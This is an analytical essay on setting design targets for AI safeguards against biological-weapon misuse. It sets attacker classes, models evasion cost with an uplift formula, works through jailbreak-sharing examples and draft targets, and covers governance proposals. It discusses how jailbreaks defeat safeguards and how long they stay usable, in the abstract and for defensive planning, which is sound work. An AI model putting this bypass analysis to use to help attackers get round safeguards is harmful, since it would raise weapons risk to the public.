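Jailbreak skill mostly determines whether someone gets past a safeguard, while field skill and access determine what they can do with the answer. Persistence affects both. A ban may deter a casual novice, but a determined one will open another account and later repeat a failed experiment.

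The "skilled individual" class most needs to be split. An expert insider and a jailbreak specialist are both skilled, but a safeguard that easily stops the insider may fail against the specialist. If the safeguard fails, the insider may be able to use the model's answer, while the specialist probably can't. Putting them in one class would either overstate the insider's ability to jailbreak the model or understate what the insider could do with its answer.

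Specialists can share their jailbreaks, so an assessor should rate the jailbreak skill a person can borrow as well as their own. Field skill is harder to borrow. Hong's participants had access to capable models for eight weeks, and most still couldn't finish the laboratory work.

Wealthy groups that lack expertise need a class of their own. Aum Shinrikyo was far too large to be a small team and far less competent than a good state program. Such a group can pay for equipment and, if necessary, for someone to find a jailbreak, so it wants the model for the expertise it hasn't managed to recruit. A safeguard may make more difference to this kind of group than to a state, because the group already has most of what else it needs and has fewer alternatives to the model than a state does.

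Four traits with three grades each would give 81 combinations, more than any developer could test, so developers would have to choose a few that match documented cases or threat information from governments. The choice should also vary by weapon, since Aum would rank higher for chemical weapons than for biological ones. State programs probably need the fewest subdivisions, but Allison and Herzog's argument applies mainly to governments that already have scientists and facilities. A government without either would have money and persistence, but a model could supply only part of what it lacked.

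## Turning an attacker class into a design target

A profile such as "determined novice" describes the attacker a developer should plan for, but not how hard the safeguards must be to bypass. If testers find that a bypass takes an expert three weeks, they can record that effort as a Common Criteria score and compare it with other attacks. Whether three weeks is enough depends on how many people would put in that much work and what they could do with the model's answers.

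### From effort to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate risk from attacker effort. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer argues that its model, with safeguards, adds no more expected harm per year than a fixed limit, T, whose size the paper leaves open.

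The attacker is a novice who acts alone, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer uses refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and account bans, and patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours. It also pays a bounty for new jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

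Paid testers then try to get answers to a set of harmful requests that experts have chosen to represent one route to a weapon. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Each tester's results form an "evasion cost" curve, which shows how many requests they got fulfilled over time. A curve is more informative than a single figure such as AISI's seven hours because it would distinguish a tester who gets one answer in the first hour and nothing more from one who fails for a week and then finds a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a near-automatic method that works as well as unrestricted access.

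Testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time attacking the model, so the developer assesses bans separately. The main testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. A second group measures how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

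The testers must be at least as capable as the novices they stand in for. The developer hires people with a record of getting past safeguards, pays them a bonus for success, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. The testers may also start with whichever requests look easiest, although a real novice would need the answers roughly in the order the work is done.

The next step is an "uplift model", which converts the curves into a yearly risk:

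risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *p(t)* gives the chance of success for someone who spends time *t* on an attempt, and *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to keep trying. To find the harm that the model adds, the developer calculates the risk with the protected model and subtracts the risk if the model didn't exist.

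The formula models safeguards as lost time. Suppose a novice using an unprotected model makes five useful requests a day and has a 2 percent chance of success after 300 requests, or 60 days. If getting those 300 answers past the safeguards takes another 90 days, the novice reaches the same 2 percent chance after 150 days. A novice who gives up after 100 days would have reached it without the safeguards but doesn't with them. The benefit of the safeguards therefore depends on how many novices would have lasted 60 days but not 150.

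Taken literally, the formula can also produce a lower risk estimate for a protected model than for no model at all. If the safeguards take up nearly all of a novice's time, the calculated chance of success falls toward zero, even though the novice could stop using the chatbot and search the internet instead. A developer should therefore never let the calculated chance fall below the chance of succeeding without the model.

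Clymer and colleagues also require testing to continue after release for as long as the model is available. If the estimated risk is heading above T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. They call the one-month deadline arbitrary but check it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed T because novices need time to finish their attempts. If a jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days, a month would be far too slow, and they leave that case as an open question.

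The method's main weakness is that experts have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage they would do, all from very little data. Clymer and colleagues describe their version as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and argue that an uncertain model is usually better than none. That seems right if the developer publishes the estimates, because critics can then change one and check whether the conclusion still holds. A developer that decides without such a model that three weeks is enough is still guessing about the attackers, but in a way nobody else can examine.

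The paper's example also assumes that the model adds serious risk only by helping novices along one route. This is hard to defend for current models, since some of the largest gains in written trials went to biologists with PhDs. AISI, which helped to write the paper, presents it as one approach among several and expects developers to adapt it to other threats.

### An invented example with 200 novices

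A much simpler calculation, using invented numbers, shows what happens when novices share a jailbreak. Suppose 200 novices a year attempt a biological attack, and that 0.1 percent succeed without a model and 1 percent succeed with an unprotected one.

| Situation | Novices with the model's help | Novices working unaided | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 200 | 0.2 |
| Unprotected model | 200 | 0 | 2 |
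| Safeguards turn back 90% | 20 | 180 | 0.38 |
| A published jailbreak reaches 60% | 120 | 80 | 1.28 |

In the third row, the 20 novices who get past the safeguards account for 0.2 expected successes, and the 180 who go back to unaided work account for 0.18. In the fourth row, someone has posted a jailbreak, and 120 novices have a working copy, including the 20 who would have gotten through anyway. The harm the model adds is the total minus the 0.2 successes expected without the model. This added harm rises sixfold, from 0.18 in the third row to 1.08 in the fourth, although the jailbreak may have been as hard to find as the developer intended.

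The fourth row assumes that the jailbreak works all year. If the developer fixes it after 30 days, the yearly figure is about 0.45 (0.38 + 0.9 × 30/365), and after 90 days it is about 0.60. The figure stays below 0.5 if the jailbreak works for no more than about 48 days. That limit applies to all published jailbreaks combined, so six that last ten days each would exceed it.

A design target therefore needs to limit how long a shared jailbreak stays usable, as well as set a minimum effort for finding one. In this example, raising the share of novices turned back from 90 to 95 percent would cut expected successes by 0.09. Reducing the time that published jailbreaks work by about five weeks a year would have the same effect and might well be cheaper.

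The calculation treats a jailbreak that works for a tenth of the year as giving a tenth of the help. This underestimates the help if a novice can collect all the important answers on the first day and keep them, and overestimates it if most of the help comes later, when an experiment fails and the novice needs to ask why. The simulation by Clymer and colleagues handles part of this by letting people keep the progress they made before the jailbreak appeared.

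### Three draft targets

The targets below are examples for safeguards against the misuse of AI for biological weapons. No standard contains them, and a developer or government would need to replace every number with one it could defend.

| | Novice | Skilled team | State program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | One person with under $30,000, six months, the best free helper model and every published jailbreak | A biologist and a jailbreak specialist with $100,000 and a year | A government with its own scientists and hackers |
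| Effort a bypass must cost | Three weeks of expert work to find a new universal jailbreak; published ones work for at most 30 days a year in total | Three months of work and at least ten verified accounts | No figure for jailbreaks; a separate target for theft |
| Layers relied on | Refusal training, classifiers, bans, bounties and fast patches | Identity checks, monitoring over weeks and restricted access to the most sensitive help | Security of the model weights |
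| Test | Run published jailbreaks and reworked versions; time experts who look for new ones | A hired team works undercover among ordinary users | Government specialists try to steal the weights |
| Left to others | Screening by companies that sell DNA; police | Laboratories' control of materials; police | Intelligence services, export controls and diplomacy |

The target for novices requires that a new jailbreak take three weeks of expert work to find, even though novices are assumed unable to invent one. This is because novices copy jailbreaks that experts supply, and fewer will appear in a year if new ones are harder to find. A minimum score for copying a published jailbreak would be pointless, so the target uses the 30-day limit instead.

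The 30 days should begin when the jailbreak first appears in public or in the developer's own records, whichever is earlier, because starting the count when somebody reports it would reward a developer for being hard to reach. The count should stop only when both the jailbreak and reworked versions of it fail. The rest of the test would apply the two limits borrowed from biometrics, one on how often each kind of attack succeeds and one on how often the model refuses harmless biology questions.

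The skilled team is harder to stop because it has no reason to publish its methods. Without a forum post to alert the developer, the response that limits harm from novices may never begin. The developer has to notice the team in its own records, where many of a biologist's questions look like ordinary work. Testers should therefore work without the monitoring staff knowing which accounts are theirs. The main results would be how many days pass before someone notices the testers and how many useful answers they have by then.

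On the general Common Criteria table, a bypass that took this team three months and ten accounts would score 22 points, or 20 if only the jailbreak specialist's skill counts. Either score is enough for AVA_VAN.4. The undercover test should also include a biologist working alone who asks only plain, professional questions. If the biologist gets everything they need without a jailbreak, the three-month figure doesn't matter.

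Three months is a long time to hold back a finished model. A developer could start testing earlier, using the previous model with the new safeguards, and repeat only part of the test on the new model. It could also release the new model to vetted users first, while the team finishes testing. Both shortcuts weaken the evidence, and the developer should report which one it took.

### State programs and the design basis threat

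If a developer required its classifier to withstand a determined government, it would end up either claiming falsely that the classifier could do so or building a model that refuses most biology questions. A state can also avoid the classifier by stealing the model's weights. Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody outside the developer is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards, which is reasonable for novices but clearly wrong for states.

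Nuclear security deals with a similar problem by dividing responsibility between the state and a facility's operator. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes a "design basis threat", a statement of the adversaries that the facility's protection must be able to stop. The state defines it, using intelligence that the operator doesn't have. The operator designs and tests its protection against those adversaries, and the state takes responsibility for anything stronger. For example, an operator might have to stop a small armed group helped by an employee, but not an army.

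AI developers currently choose which adversaries to design against, and they have a commercial reason to choose weak ones. If a government specified the adversaries instead, developers would have to design for the same novice and the same skilled team, and a buyer or regulator could compare the results. The government would also have to publicly accept responsibility for stopping state programs and carry it out.

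The comparison with a nuclear plant is imperfect. A plant stands in one country, whose police or army can reach it, whereas a chatbot has users in many countries, some of them government employees, and troops can't recover a copied file. A government might also want a capable model for its own weapons laboratories, which would make it a poor judge of which governments count as adversaries. Even against a state, though, the developer should protect the model's weights, close accounts it can link to a weapons program, and tell the authorities what it finds.

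### Attackers can use another model

A target limits what one developer's model adds to the risk, but an attacker can choose among many models. In the invented example, safeguards sent 180 novices back to working unaided. Suppose half of them switch to a second model that is equally capable and has no effective safeguards. Expected successes rise from 0.38 to 1.19, but the first developer's test results don't change. If the second model is weaker and only 0.5 percent of the people using it succeed, expected successes rise to 0.74.

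An attacker who doesn't care which model they use will pick the cheapest one to jailbreak. In FAR.AI's tests, that was Grok 4.5, at $58. Making Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to jailbreak would not stop this attacker while Grok 4.5 remained available at that price.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) warns that malicious actors can also exploit inconsistent customer identity checks, and calls for a common baseline across countries. The same reasoning supports a common minimum for safeguards, because it raises the effort needed to misuse the easiest option, which matters most to this kind of attacker.

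A common minimum doesn't entirely remove the problem. If three equally capable models each stop 90 percent of novices, and every novice tries all three, about 27 percent get past at least one (1 − 0.9³), assuming the attempts are independent. Expected successes are then about 0.69, almost twice the figure for a single model but far below the 1.19 with one unprotected competitor. The real figure could be higher or lower, because a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others, and a novice who has failed once may give up.

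Open-weight models are the hardest case, because a minimum standard for them can't rely on bans, monitoring or patches. Developers can still leave dangerous material out of the training data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) includes this measure, but notes that users can put the knowledge back through further training or by including it in a prompt, and that removing everything with a dangerous use would severely reduce the model's usefulness to scientists. A target for an open-weight model would have to state how much data, money and skill it takes to restore the missing ability, and the developer would have to meet that target before release.

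In November 2026, the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases among the gaps in the country's rules. If governments don't restrict such releases, good safeguards on closed models mainly delay misuse, perhaps by the four to eight months by which open models trailed closed ones in late 2025. Microsoft wants governments and companies to use the period before a capability spreads to strengthen whatever it could be used to attack, and recommends better screening of customers and genetic sequences. A few months would be enough to patch a lot of software, but probably not to change how an industry screens its orders.

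### Grading the hazard instead

Applying the same minimum to every model would be wasteful, because a small model with little knowledge of biology doesn't need a three-month undercover test. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal from November, would grade models by how dangerous they are and require stronger safeguards at each higher level. It bases this approach on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels.

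Under the proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would define the levels with the national laboratories and with defense, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, and check whether the safeguards match each model's level.

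Hazard grading answers Caudle's complaint about IEC 62443, that protection should depend on the consequences of an attack. It also avoids guesses about who the attackers are, and a developer can measure what a model can do before anyone attacks it. Developers' capability thresholds already work partly this way.

A hazard level doesn't determine what a safeguard must withstand. An examiner who knows a model is in the second-highest level still has to decide whether ten hours of resistance to a skilled tester is enough. If the level is defined as a list of required features, it will have the same weakness as an IEC 62443 certificate. Biosafety levels can rely more on lists because a virus doesn't deliberately look for ways around the laboratory's procedures.

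Testing the levels against real incidents will be easier for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, where there have been very few cases. Six months is a short time for this work, but companies could at least raise objections to a rough first version.

The two approaches complement each other, since the hazard level can determine which attacker classes a model must withstand, and those classes can determine how to test it. A model that gives nobody meaningful help with weapons would need no misuse target. One that helps novices with a known weapon would have to meet the novice target. One that helps specialists develop a new weapon would have to meet both the novice and skilled-team targets, and its weights would need tighter security.

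Someone would still have to decide how to order the levels, because helping many novices can be more dangerous than helping a few experts. Tests of a model's capabilities should therefore report whom it helps, and the hazard level should reflect how many such people there are and how much damage each could do.

### Where developers could write their targets

The easiest place to set this target is a developer's own safety framework. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from capability levels, so Google could add an attacker class and a pass rule to each misuse level. METR (2025) has published an example framework with a section on risk tiers, which draws mainly on the EU's code of practice and secondarily on California's SB 53. METR doesn't claim that following it would reduce risks to an acceptable level. A company that used it as a starting point could state which attackers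 the safeguards must stop at each tier.

However, a company can change its own framework, and it also chooses how much risk to accept. Clymer and colleagues' method can't approve or block a release without a value for T, which testing cannot supply. The Commons committee put defining harms and acceptable risks first on its list of gaps. In China, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has an appendix on principles for grading AI risks, where attacker classes would fit naturally.

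US law may eventually require something similar. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A target would help settle disputes between a developer and the secretary over what is reasonable, because the developer could show that it named a plausible attacker, tested against that attacker and passed.

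The nearest deadline comes from the White House accord on AI, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments that six US companies signed in September. The six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have since agreed to each hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

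These will be the companies' own standards, and they may not cover misuse. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes controls to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". That concerns models that misbehave, whereas a jailbroken model does what its user wants, so a company would have to choose to add a misuse target.

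Auditors give a company a reason to adopt a specific target. Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. An auditor can check whether published jailbreaks worked for more than 30 days in the past year, but can do little to verify a claim that safeguards are "robust". Of the draft targets, a company could most plausibly adopt this 30-day limit by the end of January, because the jailbreaks are already public and the company can test them against its own model every day.
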